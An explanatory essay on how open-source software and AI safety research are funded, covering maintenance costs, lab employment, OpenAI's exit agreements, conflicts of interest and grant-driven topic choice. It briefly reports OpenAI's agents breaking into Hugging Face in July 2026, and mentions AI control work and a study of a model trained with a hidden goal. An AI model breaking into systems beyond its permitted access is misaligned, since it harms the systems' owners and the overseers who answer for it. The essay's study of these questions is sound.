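Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is one of the few public funders that pay for software like xz. It began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund and committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects in its first two years. It looks for components that much other software depends on, even if the project has few followers, and pays for agreed work on them, such as better tests or the repair of old code. However, users keep sending requests after a contract ends. The agency has since added a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for ongoing work, which suits upkeep better.

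Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, focuses on security. Microsoft and Google started it in 2022 with $5 million. It has paid for security staff at the foundations behind the programming languages Python and Rust. Those staff have time to handle security reports for a whole community, but the funding doesn't pay a small library's maintainer to answer ordinary questions.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money. A month later, Anthropic announced $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, including some to the same two groups. AI tools had begun to find faults faster than maintainers could check them, as happened at curl, so the companies were helping to pay for work that their own products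 create. At $250,000 a year per person, $12.5 million would pay 50 people for one year, which would help a few large foundations a lot but provide little for each project if divided among thousands.

A German public agency can fund software because the public depends on it. Companies tend to fund software that affects their own products or reputation, though they can often decide faster and provide technical help. Either can stop paying, the agency after an election or the company after a bad quarter, so a project with only one of them as its funder should plan for losing that money.

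A company can also buy the organisation behind the software. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets and maintains Transformers, a library that researchers use to load and run models. The price is about a thousand times the companies' joint security donation, although Nvidia gets a business in return.

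Lerner and Tirole's reasoning suggests that Nvidia might keep its promise because free models and good software increase demand for the chips it sells. But Nvidia could support its own chips better than its rivals' chips. If it did, other developers could copy the open-source code and keep developing it under another name. Replacing the free storage and downloads would be much harder, because those cost money every month.

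### Who keeps safety tools working

Three widely used safety tools show how different the arrangements can be.

Inspect is open-source software that evaluates AI models by giving them tasks, letting them use tools in a closed environment and scoring the results. The UK AI Security Institute released it in 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The institute needs Inspect for its own tests, so it has a reason to keep paying staff to work on it. The main risk to this funding is a change in the government's budget or priorities. If the funding ended, outside users could maintain the code, but they would have to replace people who know it well.

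TransformerLens lets researchers see and change what happens inside a language model while it runs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created it in 2022. Joseph Bloom, who was then living on research grants, later took over its maintenance, followed by Bryce Meyer. The library has therefore depended more on individuals than Inspect has. When a maintainer's grant ends, they may take another job and be able to work on the library only in the evenings.

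NNsight, from a research group at Northeastern University, does a similar job. It works with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs large models on shared computers for researchers who don't have enough of their own. A grant for a tool like this has to cover computers as well as programmers. The US National Science Foundation gave the service $9 million in 2024. If that money ran out, researchers could still use NNsight on their own machines, but they could lose access to models too big for those machines.

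An unmaintained library usually keeps working until a new version of Python or PyTorch, the software on which most AI research runs, breaks the installation. New models are also released that the library can't load. TransformerLens and NNsight both rely on Hugging Face's Transformers library, so a change there can break them too. Researchers who need the tool repair their own copies, which gradually diverge, making it harder for one group to check another's results.

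### A year's upkeep for one library

To see what it would cost to avoid this, imagine an interpretability library with a few thousand users. In a year, its maintainer might deal with the following:

- 600 questions and bug reports at 45 minutes each, or 450 hours
- 250 proposed code changes at two hours each, or 500 hours
- 12 new families of models at 30 hours each, or 360 hours
- 12 releases at 15 hours each, or 180 hours
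- documentation and security, at 200 hours

That comes to 1,690 hours, or about one full-time year after holidays. The budget might look like this.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lead maintainer | $180,000, plus 25 per cent for taxes and benefits | $225,000 |
| Second maintainer | One day a week at the same rate | $45,000 |
| Computing | Tests on AI chips before each release | $15,000 |
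| Security review | $40,000 every second year | $20,000 |
| Host organisation | 10 per cent of the above, for accounts and contracts | $30,500 |
| Total | | $335,500 |

All these numbers are assumptions, and a real project should replace them with counts from its own records. The second maintainer can check releases and take over if the first leaves or falls ill.

Small donations almost certainly couldn't pay for this. The library would need about 5,600 people giving $5 a month, while the most popular developer in Shimada and colleagues' data had 1,342 sponsors.

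The project would cost less if the lead maintainer worked half-time, handling only 200 reports and 100 code changes a year and adding four model families instead of 12. The total would fall by only 37 per cent, to about $212,000, because the other costs would stay much the same. The project would have to tell users which requests it would ignore; otherwise the maintainer would end up working full-time for half the pay.

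A funder can also compare the $335,500 budget with the cost of leaving the library unfunded. Suppose each research group that uses the library would then lose three weeks of an engineer's time a year repairing its own copy. If an engineer costs $225,000 a year, that is about $13,000 per group. With 30 groups, the total loss would be about $390,000, which is more than the budget, so shared maintenance is worth paying for. With fewer than 26, it would be cheaper to let each group maintain its own copy, unless incompatible copies were spoiling their research. No single group would pay $335,500 to save $13,000, so even a very useful library may need an outside funder.

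The grant should allow for an orderly change of maintainer. An early decision on renewal would help, as it does for research groups. The funder could also set aside three months' costs, about $84,000, for a handover. In those months the lead would write down how to make a release, pass the publishing rights to someone already known in the project and help that person through at least one release. If nobody suitable comes forward, the lead should publish a final tested version and tell users that the project has no maintainer, which would be safer than giving the publishing rights to the first stranger who offers to help.

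## Using AI companies' money: safety jobs, company grants and independence

Money from AI companies reaches safety research in three ways. The companies employ safety researchers, they give grants and compute to people outside, and their shares make founders, staff and investors rich enough to donate. A company can tell its employees what to work on. Its only control over outside researchers is that it can stop funding them, and it has no formal say over shareholders' gifts. But donors who still own shares lose money when the company does badly, so their gifts can also involve a conflict of interest.

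### Working inside a frontier company

Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) writing about the risks of advanced AI, then left for Anthropic in November 2025. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, said he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Outsiders can criticise the document that describes this character, but only Anthropic's staff can write it and see what happens when they train a model on it.

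Carlsmith also wanted to see how his ideas would fare in practice, after years of writing about AI companies from a distance. He thought frontier companies were unusually well placed to publish safety research on the newest models, show the public how models misbehave and set standards that rivals might copy. Anthropic seemed to him more likely than most to do these things, but he was wary of relying on it to do so when that would badly hurt its business.

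Some research needs a company's models and compute. Suppose a nonprofit finds a training method that stops a small model from lying. Only the company can train its largest model with that method to see whether it still works. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that this kind of work goes most smoothly inside a company. He once believed the same of most safety work, but now calls that view "a bad take". He thinks groupthink and shared habits keep company researchers to a fairly narrow range of approaches.

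People also take these jobs to influence decisions, or to warn the public if something goes badly wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that few would probably be able to give such a warning. Companies will probably show their most sensitive results only to senior researchers, and restrict access further as the stakes rise, so a junior engineer who joins mainly to warn the public may never see the results that would justify a warning. A whistleblower may also get only one chance, and would need evidence clear enough to convince outsiders.

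### Why others stay out

The main objection is that safety staff help the company compete. Their methods can make products easier to sell, as human feedback did for chatbots. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic people who then make the models more capable. Fortune (2024) described this attraction more favourably when Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, suggesting that a company's safety record might become important in hiring. Nobody has measured how many capabilities researchers a good safety team attracts, so it is hard to say how much of the team's benefit this recruitment cancels.

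Some insiders reply that if a cautious company slowed down alone, less cautious rivals would carry on and hire its staff. This is a fair reason for the company not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason for any one person to join it, because the company will probably exist either way.

Carlsmith accepts much of the critics' case. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and says no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a job at a company that is harmful overall can be worth doing if the person's own work does enough good.

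One reader said the essay read like a full justification for not taking the job, and suggested that Carlsmith campaign for an international treaty instead. The comparison is useful because people Anthropic wants to hire usually have other good options. Carlsmith said his main doubt was whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking.

A company can also change its mind about safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Nobody at OpenAI had been able to enforce the promise, though Leike was able to continue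 similar work at Anthropic. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic, but his strongest concession is that concentrating so many safety researchers there is risky. He worries that they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company and leave the field exposed if it goes wrong.

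Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish. He needs the company's approval to publish writing about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells its communications staff what he plans to write about AI. Other candidates could ask for similar terms, though criticising colleagues would still be uncomfortable.

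### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned.

Employees normally keep equity once they have worked long enough for it to vest. OpenAI gave its staff units that entitled them to a share of future profits, but its documents let the company cancel vested units. OpenAI could also decide who took part in the occasional sales where staff exchanged units for cash, so a former employee might keep the units but never be able to sell them. Piper found that some people had only seven days to sign.

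Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI will cancel them if she refuses to sign. Refusing has an expected cost of $600,000, while if she signs, she loses only the right to criticise the company. The threat can keep her quiet even if OpenAI would never carry it out, so Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity was only partly reassuring.

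Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. His signature showed that he had approved the power, but not that he had read or remembered it.

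Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made them the same promise.

Until then, outsiders couldn't take silence from former OpenAI staff as a sign that they were satisfied. The same applies to Anthropic's earlier years, when, according to Carlsmith, it also used secret non-disparagement agreements. He thinks this was wrong, but says Anthropic has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

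Withdrawing the threat didn't remove the financial reason to keep quiet. A former employee who owns $2 million of a company's shares loses $200,000 if her criticism lowers the price by 10 per cent. An employee whose shares haven't vested can lose all of them by resigning in protest, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

### Should safety staff own shares?

In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares. His work might lead him to conclude that further training or release would be unsafe, and acting on that conclusion could cost him a fortune.

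Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, and greatest for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. But he also cared about how much he could donate, his own security and freedom, and helping his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role changed.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that the value of their shares hardly affected their advice, and that friends, status and wanting to avoid mistakes influenced it more. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that sways them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no strong reason to take their word for it.

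A company could avoid relying on anyone's word by paying safety evaluators entirely in cash, at the same total value as other staff, and forbidding them to buy its shares. This is easier for a listed company, because the public share price shows how much cash would replace the shares. Asking safety staff to refuse shares without replacing them with cash would be worse, because safety jobs would then pay less than jobs improving the models. Even evaluators paid in cash wouldn't be fully independent, because they could still fear losing a well-paid job.

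One reason to let some safety employees own shares in their company is that an employee who asks colleagues to delay a release may be more persuasive if the delay will cost her money too. Owning shares helps less in persuading outsiders, many of whom suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to advertise its power.

### Irving's case for leaving the companies

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving said that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. He argued that the companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government institute or a nonprofit. He thinks people overlook this because they see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular idea, when a colleague would probably pick up some of it if they left.

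As a rough model of when this works, suppose the companies have 100 safety researchers and government has 10, and the value of each group's work grows with the square root of its size.

- The hundredth company researcher adds √100 − √99, or about 0.05.
- An eleventh government researcher would add √11 − √10, or about 0.15.
- If all 100 moved, the total would fall from 13.2 to 10.5, so a mass departure would do harm.

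Irving also says it would probably be bad if everyone left at once. The model assumes people are equally useful inside and outside the companies. If access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute made each company researcher more than about three times as useful, the hundredth researcher should stay. The argument for leaving therefore matters most to people whose research doesn't need that access.

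In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026), Irving said that a government job instead lets staff work with national security agencies, advise on policy directly and reach other governments. He found that foreign officials paid more attention to independent evaluators' results when the institute presented them alongside its own. He also said that the institute finds strong junior staff much more easily than senior researchers, which suggests that an experienced person would add most.

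Irving has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, because he co-founded Resolution, and the interview included a pitch for jobs there. He had just left government for family reasons, but he remained an adviser to the institute and offered to talk to people interested in joining it. A researcher can assess his central claim without trusting him by asking who would take over her work if she left and whether an outside post would otherwise stay empty.

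### Grants and compute for outsiders

Researchers can take company money without becoming employees. How independent it leaves them depends a good deal on who chooses the projects.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. At first the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it with an advisory committee that included independent experts and company staff. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, has managed the fund directly since then, according to Manifund. The fund announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down. It plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

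The Alignment Project keeps more distance between the companies and the grantees. The UK AI Security Institute runs it and chooses the projects with help from outside experts. Its pool of over £27 million combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a contribution of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and said the money would not influence how the institute selected projects. There is no full public breakdown of the contributions.

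Pooling helps because no single company can end a grantee's funding by leaving. But the institute also tests some of these companies' models and depends on them for access before release, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

Nvidia values its pledge of compute for British research at about $50 million a year. Over five years, that is roughly seven times the Alignment Project's whole pool. Manifund describes the pledge without mentioning who will allocate the compute or on what terms. Nvidia has less reason than OpenAI to mind a finding that OpenAI's model is unsafe, but it has a reason to prefer research that helps people use more AI. Researchers who build their tools around its chips may also become customers when the gift ends.

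Grant conditions can also protect a donor's business without affecting research results. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, pays its safety awards to researchers' institutions in the United States or Britain. Small startups can qualify unless they sell AI training data.

Some funding calls combine company money with money from other sources. A 2026 call on the safety of interacting AI agents offered up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation. An applicant who wants to avoid company money would have to ask which funder would fund the grant.

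### What medicine found about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied the effect of company money for much longer than AI researchers have. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, published the review.

Studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 of every 100 other studies found a benefit, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that matched their results.

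The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A sponsor can influence a result in ways these checks miss, such as comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's or not publishing a bad result. Companies may also choose to test the products most likely to work, which would produce part of the gap without any distortion.

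The closest equivalent in AI is a company paying an evaluator to test its model before release. The company clearly prefers one answer, and the evaluator could oblige by choosing easy tests or by giving up early on attempts to make the model misbehave. AI evaluators also have fewer safeguards than drug researchers, who often have to register a trial in advance and show the data to a regulator.

The evidence from medicine is less relevant to a grant for interpretability or alignment theory, where there may be no product to test and no obviously favourable result. The bias could go the other way if a company benefits from research that makes its models look powerful. The medical evidence is therefore a reason to examine company-funded work more closely, but readers can't simply discount its results by 27 per cent.

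### Refusing money and giving away shares

Funders and evaluators handle these conflicts very differently. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

| Organisation | Arrangement | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation | Takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy | A company can't threaten its budget | Other donors may own AI shares |
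| Coefficient Giving | By default, gives away the equity from its AI and biosecurity investments | It doesn't keep a stake in companies that its policy grants could affect | Its donors' own shares and its staff's personal ties |
| METR | Takes no company payment for evaluations | It doesn't need to please companies to earn fees | It needs their models, and has accepted free access and compute credits |
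| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI and controls it | It can make the company act on a safety finding | It loses money if a finding hurts OpenAI |

Astralis's rule is the easiest for outsiders to understand. The rule excludes some potential large donors who are sincerely worried about their employers, but Astralis still expects to raise about $100 million in 2026. Astralis also says that no single donor dominates its funding, which protects its grantees from depending on one donor.

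According to Manifund, Coefficient forecasts that its arrangement could give the Against Malaria Foundation shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. One weakness is that Coefficient could still benefit indirectly when the shares rise. It also supports global health, and a valuable block of shares might let it give the malaria charity less cash than it otherwise would have.

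Giving away shares doesn't remove personal ties either. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Smith called Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expected it to handle much of the new AI philanthropy. Coefficient therefore has reasons to avoid offending people who may bring it a great deal of money, though this doesn't show that it treats Anthropic leniently.

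The OpenAI Foundation has the largest conflict of interest in dollar terms. If one damaging report lowered the value of its $167 billion stake in OpenAI by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose $1.67 billion, more than the minimum of $1 billion it has said it expects to give each year. It could reduce the problem by letting an independent panel choose its safety grants and by paying for several years in advance, so that grantees would have less to fear from publishing awkward results.

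### Does outside scrutiny depend on share prices?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Stan pointed out that Coefficient funds Redwood and that it expects AI wealth to greatly increase American philanthropy. She concluded that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

This is an exaggeration for now. Coefficient's two main donors made most of their fortune from Facebook. Most holders of Anthropic shares can't sell them yet, so the projected boom can't have paid for Redwood's investigation.

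But some safety funders owned AI shares before the stock-market listings. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. These investors or their foundations pay for much of the safety research done outside the companies. Some may since have sold their shares or given them away, so a grantee would have to ask what they still own.

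The new donors may be more exposed to a fall in share prices. An Anthropic employee said in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay that the company adds three shares for each one that early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one share for each one that later employees give, on up to a quarter. If an early employee gives $10 million of shares, the charity gets shares worth $40 million, but it receives only $20 million if the price halves before it sells them. The same employee believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to acquire more shares, hoping to give more later.

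A fall in AI share prices could therefore hurt outside groups while companies are cutting their own safety teams. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* discusses a possible large influx of money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing. A group that hires because it expects that money would have to shrink if it didn't arrive.

When share prices rise, donors have more money to give, but those who keep their shares also have more to lose from a critical report or a strict law. Some have still funded their critics. But an evaluator that knows who its donors are may become a little more careful about what it publishes, even if nobody asks it to.

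Donors can reduce both risks by selling shares as soon as the rules allow and putting the proceeds into ordinary investments. An evaluator that costs $10 million a year could run indefinitely on a diversified endowment of about $250 million by spending 4 per cent of it each year. A reserve of $30 million would cover only three years but would be much easier to raise. Government money depends less on share prices, though a government that wants its AI companies to succeed also has a conflict of interest.

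### Before accepting the money

A researcher or nonprofit should get written answers to most of these questions before signing.

- Who chooses the projects? Can anyone from the company, or anyone who owns its shares, block one?
- Can the company see results before publication? A right to remove trade secrets within 30 days is reasonable, but a right to refuse publication is not.
- Can it end the grant or withdraw access to its models because it dislikes a finding? Money that has already arrived is safer than a promise.
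- Does the agreement restrict criticism, during the grant or afterwards, and can the grantee publish its terms?
- How long could the group manage without the money? If a company provides $1.5 million of a $5 million budget, six months' protection takes a reserve of $750,000.
- What would it cost to replace donated compute or model access at market prices, and could the project continue without it?
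- Which staff, board members and donors own shares in a company that the group studies? Can someone without shares check the work?
- What result would embarrass the funder most, and who has the final say on publishing it? If the answer is the funder, the group shouldn't call the work independent.

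## How funding changes what researchers study

A funder that never interferes with a grantee's results can still influence research by choosing which topics to pay for. How much this changes research depends on whether researchers will switch topics to get the money. If a funder spends $5 million on a neglected topic and most of the money goes to people who already study it, they will do more work, but few new people will join them.

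### The price of a new direction

The most direct estimate of how much funding scientists want in return for changing research direction comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) based this estimate on targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. The NIH also runs open competitions, in which scientists propose their own topics.

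He first measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. His software looked for topics that two documents shared and gave more weight to rare ones, so biofilms as a shared topic would count for more than DNA. He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. The data covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800 of them.

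In a simplified version of his model, the appeal of a call is a × S + b × P − d × N, where S is how close the call is to the scientist's past work, P is the money available and N is the number of rivals the scientist expects.

- If the call moves away from the scientist's past work by ΔS, its appeal falls by a × ΔS.
- Extra money ΔP makes up for this when b × ΔP = a × ΔS, so ΔP = (a/b) × ΔS.
- In one version of the estimates, a is 17.5 and b is 4.1, in extra applications per 10,000 pairings for each standard deviation of closeness or money. It therefore takes about 4.3 standard deviations of money to make up for one of closeness.

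Competition matters because more funding attracts more applicants. When Myers left competition out of his analysis, money appeared to have only a little over half the effect. Scientists can't know in advance how many others will apply, so he predicted the number from how similar each funding call was to other scientists' past work.

Myers concluded that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to change research topic by one standard deviation. An earlier version of the paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation isn't a big change. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers says that testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very close next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about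 one standard deviation further away.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30 per cent, a change that is common in the data. This amount is much more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. The scientist would have to spend it on research, not keep it as a fee for switching.

Most people who applied to a funding call were already working on something similar. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to the call's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

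The calls did influence those who won. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers thinks targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

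These figures may overstate the cost of changing direction. NIH staff often aim calls at areas where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may avoid some of those areas for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Biomedical researchers may also need new machines that cost over $100,000 each, while a machine-learning researcher can often study a new topic with the same chips and much of the same code. Getting AI safety researchers to switch topics therefore probably takes less money, though nobody seems to have estimated how much less.

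### Long grants that allow failure

A funder can also leave the topic open and give researchers time to try something risky. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. He later said that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't got strong results in time.

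In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether a more patient funder gets bolder research. They studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and normally renews their appointments at least once. Scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of money while they look for other funding. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years, and renewal depends much more on early results.

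HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, so average NIH grantees are a poor comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who relied on grants from the NIH and other funders. They estimated each scientist's probability p of getting an HHMI appointment from factors such as influential papers, past NIH funding and career age. In one method, they weighted each prizewinner by p/(1 − p), so that someone with an 80 per cent chance of appointment counted as four people and someone with a 20 per cent chance as a quarter. This made the comparison group more like the HHMI scientists. After dropping people with no good match, they had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners.

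For their preferred estimates, Azoulay and colleagues also compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment. HHMI support was associated with 39 per cent more papers overall and about 97 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. The HHMI scientists also used newer keywords, and their earlier and later keywords overlapped about 10 per cent less than those of the comparison group. Their output didn't exceed the comparison group's until four or five years after the appointment, so a funder that judged them after two years would have seen no benefit.

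The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research. But if the scientists published 39 per cent more papers in total, the proportion of these less-cited papers may not have risen. The keywords are better evidence that the scientists tried new things.

The matching could account only for differences that show up in a scientist's record. HHMI's judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new anyway. HHMI labs also had generous budgets and may have attracted better students. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded labs. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work for many more scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the model could be expanded.

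Even if HHMI's terms caused all of this, the scientists chose the new topics themselves. Long, open grants suit a funder that wants new ideas and doesn't know where they will come from, but they are less useful for getting more work done on a particular topic.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

Prizes can draw attention to a topic without paying most of the people who then study it. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 2,900 awards of 405 prizes, such as the Turing Award, between 1970 and 2007. It links each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 prizewinning topics.

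Ten years after the prize, these topics were producing 40 per cent more papers a year than similar topics without one. They were also attracting 37 per cent more new researchers and 47 per cent more of their discipline's most-cited scientists. Nearly half of the new researchers had never published before. People who haven't yet specialised can change direction more easily, so prizes may work partly by influencing them.

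Prize committees may choose topics that are already rising. Jin and colleagues therefore matched each winning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate, on six measures, in each of the previous ten years. This accounts for any earlier rise in the number of papers, citations or researchers. But a committee may know about a new method that will soon make a topic much easier to study, which past growth wouldn't reflect. Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal. About 40 per cent of the winning topics did not outgrow their matches.

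Another problem is that each prize is linked to everything the winner is known for, about four topics on average, when the committee may have meant to honour only one of them. Some of the growth may therefore come from interest in a famous scientist's work as a whole.

More grant money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues checked 2,853 NIH-funded topics and found that their NIH funding stayed about level after the prize. Topics grew more when the prize was for recent work or specific to one discipline, while prize money made a smaller difference. The Corrigibility Research Fund's payments for finished work also reward recent research on a narrow topic, but few people outside the field have heard of them, so they are unlikely to have as much influence as a famous scientific prize.

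### What AI safety grants and papers cover

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post from October 2024, is the best-known count of AI safety grants by topic. It found that 68 per cent of that year's technical safety grant money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, went to evaluation and benchmarking. But the post came out before the end of the year and covered only about $28 million in grants. The evaluation grants it counted, about $19 million, were 11 per cent of the $168 million that Coefficient committed that year to technical safety, security and building up the field.

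Much of this concentration probably came from one request for proposals. Open Philanthropy asked in November 2023 for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, so it was likely to make many such grants in 2024. Its next large technical call, in February 2025, was much broader, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas, including interpretability, models that pretend to be aligned, and theory.

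There seems to be no equally detailed count for 2026, but Coefficient Giving has named four large AI grants and their amounts. Resolution's grant funds alignment, and Redwood's funds work such as AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Epoch AI's $68 million funds benchmarks, data and economics, and the fourth grant funds the mathematicians' institute. Even if all of Epoch AI's grant counted as evaluation, it would be about 22 per cent of the four grants' total. Coefficient picked these examples for an announcement, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the balance has changed since 2024.

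Coefficient also relies less on publicly naming research topics. According to Manifund, it had two open requests for proposals at the start of November 2026, one for training and other ways to build up the field, and one for programmes and events. Its staff find most grantees themselves, so they can steer the field without publishing a list of topics.

Other funders have different priorities. Macroscopic's include cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Jaan Tallinn's include off-switches, controls built into AI chips and certification of data centres. Applicants can see from these lists which topics a funder favours, but not how much it spends on each.

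Two studies have counted what AI companies publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three topics that they didn't expect companies to have much more reason to study later:

- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them
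- the safety of many AI systems interacting
- safety by design, which means building systems with safety guarantees from the start

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among the 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Much less research covered what happens once people use the models, including in health care and finance.

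Both studies could count only published work, and companies may keep some safety research secret to avoid helping attackers. The gaps can also close quickly, so a 2024 count that found little work on a topic doesn't show that the topic is still neglected. In 2025 Anthropic published a model organisms study in which it trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. In 2026 Google DeepMind helped fund the $10 million call on interacting AI agents.

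### Did funders cause the clusters?

When many grantees work on similar projects, the funder may have steered them there, or the funder and the researchers may have reacted to the same evidence. For example, once AI agents could use computers and write software, both had good reason to want better tests of what agents can do.

AI companies don't depend on philanthropic grants, yet their papers also shifted towards testing, which is some evidence that researchers would have moved that way without the grants. But the companies also had commercial reasons to test their models, and governments were starting to ask for results, so their shift doesn't show what an academic without those pressures would have done.

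Myers's results also make it less likely that funders persuaded many established researchers to change topic. A call for proposals is more likely to select people who already work on related topics. It can still change the field, because those people can hire students and others have to find money elsewhere. But a funder's list of grants will make its influence look larger than it is.

Several comparisons would help to separate the two explanations.

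| What to compare | If funders steer researchers | If both follow the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the call and the start of each project | Most projects begin after the call | Many begin before it |
| Winners and applicants who narrowly missed | Mainly winners take up the topic | Both groups take it up |
| Researchers with secure money from elsewhere | They keep their old topics | They move too |
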